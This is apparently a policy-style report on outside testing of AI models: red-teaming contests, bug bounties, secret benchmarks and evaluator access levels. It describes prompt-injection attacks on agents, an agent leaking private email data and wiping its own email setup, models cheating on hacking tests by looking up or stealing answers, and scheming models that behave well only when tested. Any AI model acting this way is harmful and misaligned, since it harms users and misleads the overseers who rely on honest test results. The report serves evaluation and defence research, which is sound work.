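A second Singapore challenge, in January 2026, was closer to a security test. More than 80 testers from 14 countries spent three hours trying to extract hidden strings from seven simulated apps, each in English and in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates for four types of attack. Attacks that exploit how a model splits text into pieces, such as asking for a secret in encoded form, worked on 21.59% of attempts in English and 52.54% in regional languages. Attempts to override the app's instructions worked about equally often in both. Appeals to authority or social custom worked more often in English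 (37.56%) than in regional languages (26.26%).

The gap between languages can be much wider in a single case. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and over an hour to extract a secret from an app in English. The same app revealed it in Khmer when the participant asked whether it knew any special words. The apps ran on two fairly small models, and some had deliberately weak security, so the results are better evidence about the language gap than about how well the strongest systems keep secrets.

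### Competitions for prize money

Gray Swan Arena, the public attack platform, ran a much larger test from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated jobs for an AI agent, each with a rule to break. In one, a shopping assistant had information that its customer was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. Participants didn't know which company's model they were attacking. Automated judges ruled first, and government experts were available for appeals.

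All 22 models in the contest broke their rules repeatedly, on every type of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most of these models broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within about ten tries.

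Gray Swan held a successor late in 2025, in which attackers could use only hidden instructions and generally also had to conceal the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks a user's email. The attacker writes a marketing message that makes the assistant mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

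Attacks again succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. Both models are now about a year old, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The results on how attacks transfer between models are more lasting. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One attack template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes of wording in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

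| | Singapore 2024, in person | Singapore 2024, online | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 54 | 308 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | Not given | Not given | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Submitted for judging | 2,209 | 3,104 | Not given | 67,634 |
| Accepted as successes | 1,335 | 1,887 | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per tester | 25 | 6 | 31 | 19 |
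| Source | IMDA | IMDA | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |

The headline success rates from the two contests measure different things. The spring contest's 12.7% counts sessions, in which an attacker could try many times, while the later range of 0.5% to 8.5% counts attempts. Per attempt, the success rate was 3.4% in the spring contest and 3.2% in its successor, so the headline figures don't show that agents became much safer within a year. Even the per-attempt rates aren't really comparable, because the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed.

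The later contest also favored attackers, who saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker gets one message and no follow-up. But even an attack with a 0.5% success rate has many chances to work against an agent that reads thousands of emails a day.

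Gray Swan has continued the series with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the same report, Reflection describes a newer event that it co-sponsors as a three-week public bounty on hidden-instruction attacks against the harnesses that companies ship. That would address one complaint about the earlier contests, which was that they used simulated tools.

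### Twenty researchers and six agents

A contest with a fixed target and one turn per attack can't reveal failures that develop over several days, with several people giving an agent instructions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server, permanent storage and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents. Only lab members and interested collaborators could take part, but the full chat logs are public.

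The team identified at least ten significant security breaches. In one test, an agent refused to give a researcher the social security number in its owner's email. The researcher, who had no authority over the agent, then asked for the whole email and received it unredacted, including the number, bank account and medical details. The same researcher told a different agent that time was running out and got a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

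A third case would be hard to write as a contest task. A researcher asked an agent to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner could still see the email on the provider's website, but the agent could not use the account until he repaired the set-up.

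Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. They argue that one counterexample proves a vulnerability exists, whereas proving that a system is robust takes a great deal of evidence. They also published five cases in which the attack failed, a kind of result that public contests seldom describe in detail. The agents had unusually free access to their machines and ran on early, buggy software. A company with a more careful set-up could avoid some of the agents' failures, but it would still have to check whether it had.

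### A thousand amateurs or ten experts?

Suppose *N* testers work independently, and each has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw. The chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each outsider has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw, ten outsiders have about a 5% chance of finding it between them, and a thousand have a 99% chance. Ten insiders with a 20% chance each reach 89%. Matching them takes about 445 outsiders, roughly the number who enrolled in the ARIA pilot or entered Gray Swan's later contest. On these invented but plausible numbers, a big open exercise is worth about as much as a small expert team, and one with only ten times as many people as the expert team falls far short of it.

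The formula assumes that one tester's failure has no bearing on the next tester's chances, which is often false. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be one of two types, and an outsider has a 1% chance of finding the first type and no chance of finding the second. The average chance is still 0.5%, but a thousand outsiders find the flaw only about half the time, because they never find the second type. Flaws that show up only with special access, like some of those UK AISI found at OpenAI, are of the second type.

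Copying has a similar effect. If the thousand outsiders belong to 50 groups, and everyone in a group tries the same tricks from the same forum, they make only 50 independent attempts, and their chance of success falls from 99% to 22%. Likewise, if ten insiders share all their assumptions, their chance of success falls from 89% towards the 20% that one of them would have alone. Kennedy and colleagues similarly criticize in-house red teams as often too uniform and too attached to the developer's own categories of harm.

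Uneven skill also raises the chance that a fixed group with a given average *p* will find the flaw, but it makes the outcome depend on whether a few particular people turn up. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. For each of the four broadest attack templates, a single user produced all the successful attacks. The other 460 or so entrants mattered less than their number suggests, but the organisers couldn't have known in advance which four people to invite.

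That is the best argument for opening at least the first round to everyone. The ARIA pilot served as a qualifier for CAMLIS, which gave the second exercise a tested group without relying on job titles. In 2024, by contrast, Singapore's IMDA started with invited experts and then opened the exercise to online volunteers. The experts produced four times as many accepted findings per person, in half a day rather than 12 days. Annotators accepted about 60% of submissions from each group, so the volunteers recognised failures as reliably as the experts but submitted fewer, possibly because many of them didn't spend long on it. For 2026, IMDA went back to invitation only, with partner institutes nominating the testers.

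### What happens to an outsider who finds a flaw

Between contests, outsiders who find a flaw can report it through two main standing channels. Bug bounties pay for reports of flaws within a published scope. In coordinated disclosure, which may involve no payment, the finder tells the developer privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Both have been part of ordinary software security for years, but they fit AI models badly.

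*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reproduces the replies its researchers received when they reported a way to compromise AI agents through material that an attacker controls. The team behind the coding tool Cursor found the report ineligible because its bounty excludes prompt injection, which means planting instructions for a model to follow. OpenAI replied that problems with the content of prompts and responses were out of scope unless they had a further security impact that it could verify directly. The team behind OpenClaw, the agent software used in *Agents of Chaos*, closed the report, reasoning that a user who installs a malicious add-on has chosen to trust it, and that prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if it gets past another barrier, such as a login or a sandbox. The team behind Cline, another coding tool, agreed that the risk was real and promised to consider adding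 warnings.

These objections have some merit. Nearly anyone can get a model to misbehave somehow, so paying for every instance would soon become very expensive. Often there is also no line of code to fix. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent would probably have met OpenAI's condition, because it relied on two conventional flaws.

Still, the exclusions leave a gap in the area where the contests have found the most. OpenAI and other developers sponsor competitions that pay people to plant instructions for agents, but OpenAI's standing programmes reject the same kind of finding unless it comes with a conventional flaw. The researchers got round this by also telling security engineers at OpenAI. The new bounty on production harnesses may fill some of the gap, but it lasts only three weeks.

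In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*. Researchers would file standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement, which would make their findings easier to reproduce and sort. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for the people who use them. A shared body or system would pass each report on to everyone whose products might have the same flaw. Gray Swan's results support the third change, because an attack on one company's model often works on another's, and the other companies stay exposed if the finder tells only the first.

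Legal protection, or "safe harbour", is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and others, 2024), which Kennedy and colleagues cite, proposed that developers should not sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. Most researchers are more likely to be suspended than sued. OpenAI switched off its account bans for UK AISI, but an independent researcher using the same methods on the public product would probably lose their account before finding anything.

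Companies can fairly object that a criminal would also claim to be doing research. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions that they can check, such as prior registration, a ban on touching other people's data, and prompt private reporting. Registration makes testing slightly less open, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for letting people test without fear of losing their accounts.

### What openness costs

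Sponsors of the two Gray Swan contests paid only about $3 and $5 in prizes per successful attack, but checking the reports from such tests takes a lot of work. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event, judges worked an entire weekend to assess every report by hand, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*. IMDA called annotation the hardest part of its 2024 challenge, partly because annotators had to label each answer harmful or harmless when many were neither. They rejected about 40% of submissions.

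Gray Swan avoids much of this by writing tasks that a computer can mark. In most scenarios of the later contest, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and a second model graded the reply the user would see. About 87% of submissions failed, and no human had to read them all. But testers can report only failures the organisers thought of, so nobody could have won a prize for discovering that an agent would destroy its own email account.

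Duplicates are harder to remove. The organisers deleted exact copies, but 63 near-identical versions of the simulation attack remained among the successes they analysed. A large number of successful attacks can therefore reflect one flaw found many times. In a contest, duplicates only distort the statistics, but a company running a bounty has to decide who gets paid for them.

Open tests also risk making attacks public before anyone has a fix. Gray Swan released its test environment but only 95 attacks, all against Qwen, and none of them worked on a closed model. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and the British and American institutes received everything. This is sensible, though it protects the customers of closed models better than it protects Qwen's users. It also makes the contest only partly open, because anyone could enter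 but outsiders can't inspect most of what it found.

The organisers control only their own copy of the data. Each contestant knows the attacks they wrote, and a single post could spread a template that works on nine models. Standing disclosure programmes are meant to prevent this by giving finders a reason to wait before publishing. When a company closes a report as out of scope, the finder has no repair to wait for. Narrow scopes save companies some work but make early publication more likely.

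Finally, no one can safely give 457 strangers a model stripped of its safeguards, or the instructions for a pathogen that a test is supposed to keep secret. Early access for the public is possible, since companies entered several unreleased models in Gray Swan's first contest under false names. For dangerous material, though, open tests use harmless stand-ins such as film spoilers and recipes. Developers build separate defences for the worst subjects, such as the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use against biological misuse, so a test with spoilers can't show whether a chatbot that gives away the end of a film would also reveal a dangerous protocol.

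## Does keeping the test questions secret make the scores more reliable?

Secret questions protect a test from models that have memorised the answers or could look them up. They don't fix a faulty scoring program, and they don't stop a developer from entering many versions of a model and announcing only the best score. Secrecy also makes these problems harder for outsiders to notice.

### How a public test wears out

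Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a published question may end up in the training data along with its answer. Truong and colleagues cite an early sign of this from Codeforces, a programming contest site, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

Suppose a fraction *L* of the questions has leaked, and a model gets all of those right and answers the rest at its true success rate, *A*. Its score is then *L* + (1 − *L*)*A*. If 20% of the questions have leaked and the model's true success rate is 40%, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, which is higher than the score of a model that had seen none of the questions and has a true success rate of 50%. The same leak would add only 2 points for a model with a true success rate of 90%, so leaks raise the scores of weak models most. An evaluator who knew *L* could correct the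 score, but usually nobody knows it.

Leaked questions can skew security test results in either direction, depending on the kind of test. Leaked hacking problems make a model look more dangerous than it is. If jailbreaks leak, the developer can train the model to refuse those particular prompts while it still complies with others, so it looks safer than it is, which is usually the worse error.

A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the questions. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) describe "benchmaxxing", or fine-tuning a model on a benchmark's format and test environment. They suspect a model that has learned how capture-the-flag puzzles are usually built will do better on new puzzles, whatever its real hacking ability. If they are right, hiding the questions won't be enough to make the scores reliable as long as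 the format stays the same.

Security tests also go out of date quickly. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the data was obsolete within two years. Once the software in a test has public patches and write-ups, a high score may show only that the model has read them.

An agent with internet access can look up answers during a test, even if it hasn't memorised them. In late 2025, CAISI described searching its old test logs for such cheating. Language models read the transcripts, and people checked every successful case. One of the tests was Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions. Competitors often post their solutions online. GPT-5 downloaded one of these write-ups, searched it for the opening letters of that competition's flags, and submitted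 the result.

CAISI found three such successes by GPT-5, one by OpenAI's o3 and none by any other model. Three successes on 40 challenges could add at most 7.5 percentage points to a score, and less if the model attempted each challenge several times. In another case, agents didn't need the internet, because a configuration file they could open contained a Cybench solution by mistake.

Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's tests, though attempts were much more common. For example, models often tried to guess Cybench flags from the wording of the challenge, but never got one right. But all of these models are more than a year old, and OpenAI (2026) has since reported that its models broke into another company's servers to get the solutions to a hacking test.

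CAISI responded by running its coding tests entirely offline. In hacking tests, it still lets models install software and visit approved sites. It explains that human hackers legitimately consult documentation and that a complete ban could make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI also suggests that benchmark designers give out solutions only on request. Abdelnabi and colleagues would add "canaries", random strings hidden where an honest solver has no reason to look, and throw out the score of any agent that repeats one.

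### Loopholes and lucky scores

In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability, and a program checks whether the attack had the required effect. CAISI uses its own version, which includes some private tasks. In one task, GPT-4o had to send a specially formed request that would trap the server in an infinite loop. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the program counted this as a success. Four other models also passed tasks without using the intended vulnerability.

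Keeping the tasks private made no difference here, because the agents didn't need to know anything about them in advance. CAISI found the problem by reading transcripts. It then added a rule that such attempts count as failures, and began adopting fixes that CVE-Bench's developers had published.

Selective reporting is harder to detect because each score can be accurate. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and published only the best result.

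Suppose a developer does the same with a secret test of 200 items, and that its 27 variants all have a true pass rate of 50%. The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. On average, the best of 27 independent scores is about two standard errors above the true rate. The developer can therefore expect to announce about 57%, 7 points too high, even though no question has leaked.

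This calculation assumes that the scores are independent, but variants of one model tend to get the same questions right. If the correlation between their scores is *ρ*, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 7 points to 3.5, which could still change the order of a close leaderboard.

Lengthening the test reduces the error slowly, and the evaluator would need 800 items to halve it. Retesting the chosen variant on new questions takes less work, and its expected score there drops back to 50%. The evaluator could also publish every variant's score so that readers can see how many were tried.

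NIST guidance from February 2026 separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). This distinction helps explain what has gone wrong in the example. The variant did score 57% on those 200 questions, but that figure is a bad estimate of how it would do on others.

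### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues recommend hiding a test's content and publishing its design. They base their advice to hide the content on strategic classification, the study of how people change their behaviour to suit a rule used to judge them.

The evaluator sets a test, and the developer then decides whether to put its effort into improving the model or into raising the model's score without improving it. If training on known questions takes less effort than real improvement, a developer that cares only about the score will train on the questions. Hiding the questions makes this harder.

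Uncertainty about the scoring can also help. Braverman and Garg showed in 2020 that a rule for judging people needs some randomness to best balance accuracy against the effort people spend to look good. A test that draws its questions from a hidden pool has this randomness, since the same model may score differently on two attempts.

In 2018, the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied scoring schemes with hidden weights. Suppose a hacking test has a network part and a website part. If developers know that the network part counts for 80% of the score, they will concentrate on networks. If the evaluator says only that one part will count for 80% and the other for 20%, without saying which, developers have to work on both. In the economists' model, hiding the weights in this way can work better than the best transparent scheme, provided that the developer dislikes risk and knows its own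 strengths better than the evaluator does.

These results describe simplified agents, not measurements of AI companies, and some theoretical work suggests that secrecy can make scores less reliable. Ghalme and colleagues found in 2021 that keeping a rule secret can make it less accurate when its designer doesn't know what people believe about it. In 2022, Bechavod and colleagues showed that groups with different information differ in how well they can work out a hidden rule and improve. Similarly, a company that often submits models might learn more about a fixed secret test than a newcomer.

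Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to improve their systems. OpenAI could repair the flaws that UK AISI found in its safeguards because the testers described them in detail. OpenAI would have learned from a score on a secret test that something was wrong, but not what to fix.

Unless a test's design is public, outsiders can't tell whether a test of "general intelligence" is mostly a coding test. Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as a model. Its questions are confidential, but its owner publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. AI tests need tighter security than the SAT, because the tester often has to send each question in full to the developer's own servers, where the company can keep a copy.

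They compare four AI tests on this basis:

| | NIST's face recognition tests | SEAL | HELM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | US government | Scale AI, a data and evaluation company | Stanford | LMSys |
| Questions | Withheld | Withheld | Public, except some medical items | Users write new ones |
| Design | Protocols public, some task details withheld | General method public, specifics withheld | 42 scenarios and 7 metrics, fully documented | Ranking method public |
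| Main weakness | Outsiders see little of the exact tasks | Outsiders can't repeat it, and Scale also sells training data | Models can train on the questions | Developers can withhold weak results |

NIST's tests come closest to the proposal. Any vendor can submit an algorithm, and NIST often keeps the data secret even after a test is over. Its reports rank vendors and analyse errors, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Secrecy is harder to maintain for SEAL because it tests commercial models through their developers' interfaces, where the developers could see the prompts. Scale therefore blocks models that may already have been exposed to them.

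Chatbot Arena's operators release its prompts, answers and votes, so its questions are new rather than secret, although Truong and colleagues classify them as private. New questions are often good enough, because a model can't have trained on a question that nobody had written yet. An evaluator that can keep producing new questions can publish the old ones and let outsiders check them.

Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend something similar for security tests. They compare it to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's shopping does. A stable set of tasks would allow comparisons over time, and a second set would be updated as new vulnerabilities are disclosed. Updating the tasks is expensive because experts have to write and check them. Agents could write them instead, but if they share blind spots with the agents being tested, the tasks won't cover those blind spots.

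Berkeley RDI's 2026 security contest, *AgentCTF x AgentXploit*, gave entrants a set of released tasks to build their agents on, then scored the agents on both those tasks and a hidden set. The organisers reran each entry themselves. If an agent does much better on the released tasks than on equally hard hidden ones, its makers have probably tuned it to the released ones.

### When the design is sensitive too

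Publishing the design of a face recognition test does little harm, but publishing the design of a security test may do more, because the design can reveal which attacks a government expects or how an evaluator catches a deceptive model.

The White House's framework for testing AI models is the clearest current case. Officials declined to release key documents about it even after a freedom of information lawsuit and a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some of that material may deserve protection, but officials could say that a test measures, for example, whether a model can take over a defended company network and reveal very little about any particular enemy. They could include this, along with the evidence that the test works, in the unclassified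 explanation that five senators requested in August.

A forum post, *Closed-Source Evaluations*, makes a stronger argument for a closed design. It concerns interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings and might one day detect deception. If a developer trains a model until such a tool no longer flags it, the model may only have become better at evading detection. The post therefore proposes that trusted evaluators keep these tools to themselves and tell a developer only that its model failed, not why.

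Secrecy would protect the tool, but the developer couldn't repair the model or contest a false alarm. A commenter also doubted that evaluators had enough power to fail a leading company's model without regulation behind them. An evaluator could avoid part of the problem by using some tools openly to help with repairs and keeping others secret for a final check, while still telling the public what that check was for.

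The line between content and design is also hard to draw for the scoring rule. Truong and colleagues count the rule as content, and criticise Chatbot Arena for using a fixed, public ranking formula that developers can optimise for. But readers who don't know the rule can't tell what a score means, or notice that a program rewards any attack that crashes the server. NIST publishes its metrics for face recognition and still gets useful results. Hiding the scoring weights until the scores come out seems reasonable, but hiding the rule permanently would defeat much of the purpose of a public design.

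### NIST's new platform

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for testing models on data that their developers haven't seen. A data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task, and learns how well the top models do the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the datasets and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

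The test plans are public. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tests all ask models to interpret images:

- 641 trials on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons;
- 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome;
- 3,000 trials on spotting public safety emergencies.

At launch, NIST had results from one unnamed example model. Its road map (NIST, 2026) sets out four phases of growth towards hundreds of tests.

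None of these tests measures hacking or safeguards, so AITE can't yet show how secure a model is, but its rules are still a good template. NIST promises to post results for every submitted system and name the organisation behind it, so a developer that entered 27 variants would have results posted for all 27. The leaderboard will also show the uncertainty in each score. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

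Hosting a security test this way would be harder. A computer can check the answer to an image question against a key, but a network attack needs a live target and a way to check how the agent got in. Running a secret test on a secret model is also difficult because the test's owner and the model's owner may not want to reveal them to each other. Even for ordinary images, a company that supplied a dataset and also built models would know the answers in advance, so its own model's score on that data would mean little.

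### Is this security by obscurity?

Computer security specialists distrust secrecy as a defence. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. In modern terms, everything about a cipher can be public except the key, a secret value that its users can change.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But relying on secrecy is dangerous because it gives designers a false sense of security and hides flaws from outsiders who might have found them. NIST itself chooses encryption standards through competitions in which every candidate's design must be fully public.

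Defenders of secret tests can reply that the questions resemble a key more than a design. An evaluator can publish how it writes, selects and scores questions while hiding the ones in use, and can replace any that leak. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all secrecy in testing, and it fits Truong and colleagues' proposal well.

But test questions don't work as well as encryption keys. Changing a key takes almost no effort, whereas UK AISI needed a security company's help to build Zero Energy. Someone who learns a fifth of a long key still can't read the message, but a model that had seen a fifth of the questions gained 12 points in the example above. And a question about producing a pathogen may be dangerous to publish even after the evaluator has stopped using it.

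Following Kerckhoffs's principle, an evaluator can also check a test by giving someone everything except the questions and answers and seeing whether that person can cheat. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose giving this job to an AI agent with a fixed budget. If the agent manages to cheat, the test was relying on secrecy about more than its questions and answers. If the agent has spent, say, $10,000 without succeeding, the evaluator can treat the test as reasonably secure, though not proven secure.

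Openness has already exposed errors that a closed test could have kept hidden. In SWE-bench, a public coding test, models try to fix real faults in old versions of software. Users discovered that models could read later fixes in the software's version history. CAISI notes that because SWE-bench publishes logs of its leaderboard entries, people could go back and work out how much this had affected the results. CAISI had also been running the test with internet access, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without.

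As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators who keep test questions secret publish transcripts from a representative sample of tasks and hold out the rest. Outsiders can then catch faults in the harness and the scoring, except those that appear only in the hidden tasks. This works only if someone reads the transcripts. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix it promptly.

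### When a developer pays for the test or sees the questions

A secret test can mislead readers more than a public one if only one competitor has seen some of its questions. Suppose two models would each score 40% on questions they hadn't seen, and would correctly answer every question they had seen in training. If a fifth of a public test leaks into both models' training data, both score 52%, and readers still correctly conclude that the models are equal. If only one developer has trained its model on a fifth of a private test, that model scores 52% and its rival scores 40%, and outsiders have no leaked copy to make them suspicious.

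A developer can gain this advantage without stealing anything. It might commission the test and receive a copy, keep the questions that testers send to its servers, or buy training data from the company that writes the test. Truong and colleagues raise this last possibility about Scale, which supplies data to AI developers and also ranks their models. Even if Scale shares no test questions, the tasks it writes for training may resemble its test tasks enough to help its customers. Truong and colleagues describe a risk rather than a proven case of favouritism, but it matters beyond commercial leaderboards because Scale also works with the US government's testing centre.

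Funding can also cause trouble, because a funder may influence which abilities the test covers or when the results appear. Readers can't allow for that if they don't know who paid. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported criticism of an AI benchmarking organisation that had waited to disclose funding from OpenAI. Money doesn't change a score by itself, and developers have good reason to pay for hard tests, which take a lot of expert time to write.

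Evaluators can accept funding and still keep a set of questions that the funder never receives. They can report scores on that set separately, and publish who funded the test, who has seen which parts of it, and how many variants each developer entered. Publishing this information doesn't reveal any of the questions, though outsiders would still need some way to check it.

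## How can evaluators get deep access without leaks or accidents?

Evaluators with deeper access to a model can find more dangers, but they could also leak more. A developer that hosts a test can copy its questions. Workable methods exist for reducing both risks, although the best are new and slow. Before July 2026, fewer people worried that a model might attack outsiders during a test, but that month it happened at both OpenAI and UK AISI.

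### Protecting the model from the evaluator

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al.) describes three access levels. Each level covers what testers can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it, and includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
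| What testers can do | Send prompts, read answers and chains of thought, try versions without refusal training, switch filters on and off | Fine-tune the model on their own data, see how probable each piece of output was, see how the filters respond | Read and change the model's internal activity, train it towards a goal of their choice, inspect the filters directly |
| What the developer tells them | Standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform | How the developer ran its own tests | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data |
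| What they can detect | Obvious flaws, some jailbreaks, a rough ceiling on ability | Abilities that refusals hide, rare behaviour | Hidden behaviour that prompts don't bring out |
| When it suits | Minor updates, low-risk models | Big jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Grey-box access helps evaluators find rare behaviour that black-box testing can miss. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 tries, a black-box tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. The tester would have to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance.

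A grey-box tester can calculate the figure instead. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

*P*(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

One pass through the answer gives the 1 in 1,000 figure directly. But the tester has to think of the answer first, and the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways.

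Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples, can reveal an ability that a model has but refuses to show. If a little retraining brings the ability out, the tester knows that the refusals were hiding it, and that anyone else who can retrain the model might bring it out too.

White-box access matters most for behaviour with a narrow trigger, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase. A black-box tester would have to guess the phrase, but a white-box tester can change the model's internal activity and see whether the bad behaviour appears. Charnock and colleagues think other kinds of access are a poor substitute, because even a tester with the full training data would find a backdoor very hard to detect from outputs alone.

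Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for scheming (when a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend), has a particular interest in this argument. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote the 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. According to the summary of that paper in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their own assumptions shape which ones they try, and they may misjudge what caused an output because they don't know how the model works.

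Scheming makes all this worse, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Apollo raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An honest model could give the same answers as one that behaved well only because it recognised the test. A probe (a small program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity) might distinguish the two, and might also detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

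White-box methods have found hidden behaviour in open-weight models, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January 2026. The case for AL3 therefore depends on closed models working in much the same way, which is a reasonable but untested assumption.

#### What a short test misses

Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

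With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design a new method, build software around the model to bring out its abilities, or rerun a failed test. They fall back on standard prompts and public benchmarks, which find the obvious flaws. A model can then look incapable because the testers ran out of time. On Zero Energy, UK AISI's simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. A team that had to finish one run before correcting its set-up for the next would complete about seven runs in five days, even working around the clock. Running many copies at once would give a more reliable average, but wouldn't help the team learn from its mistakes any faster.

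Developers have reasons to keep tests short, since longer ones tie up staff and can delay a release. The model may also change during a 20-day test, leaving testers with results for a version that nobody will use. Deeper access can partly make up for a shorter test, because token probabilities give a precise estimate from fewer runs, but extra documents don't help much if testers have no time to read them.

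The worst case is no access before release. Testers then have only the public product, where filters hide what the model can do and usage limits may prevent them from collecting enough data. In September 2026, there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The next month, Britain's AI minister said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

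#### What developers fear

Developers can cite real leaks and attacks as reasons for caution about deep access. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out a commercial model's size and parts of its design. A tester who fine-tunes models and attacks filters ends up with a collection of working bypasses that would be valuable to a criminal. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer also needs staff to set up and supervise the access.

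Charnock and colleagues answer most of these objections with ordinary precautions. Testers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically, their activity can be logged, and a single liaison can handle their questions. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly within reach, which seems right because OpenAI and Anthropic have already given government testers some of the access it includes. Their answer is less convincing for AL3, since a tester who can read enough of a model's internal activity may be able to reconstruct parts of the model without downloading the weights.

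Hurel and colleagues, who work with the British think tank RUSI, tried to make this discussion more specific. Google supported the project, and it has an obvious interest in how much access evaluators get, although the paper carries a disclaimer that the views aren't necessarily Google's. The team held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies. They settled on seven categories of risk:

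- model theft, by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers;
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one;
- model manipulation, such as inserting a backdoor;
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- credential compromise, in which someone steals an evaluator's login;
- access persistence, in which an evaluator's access continues after the test is over.

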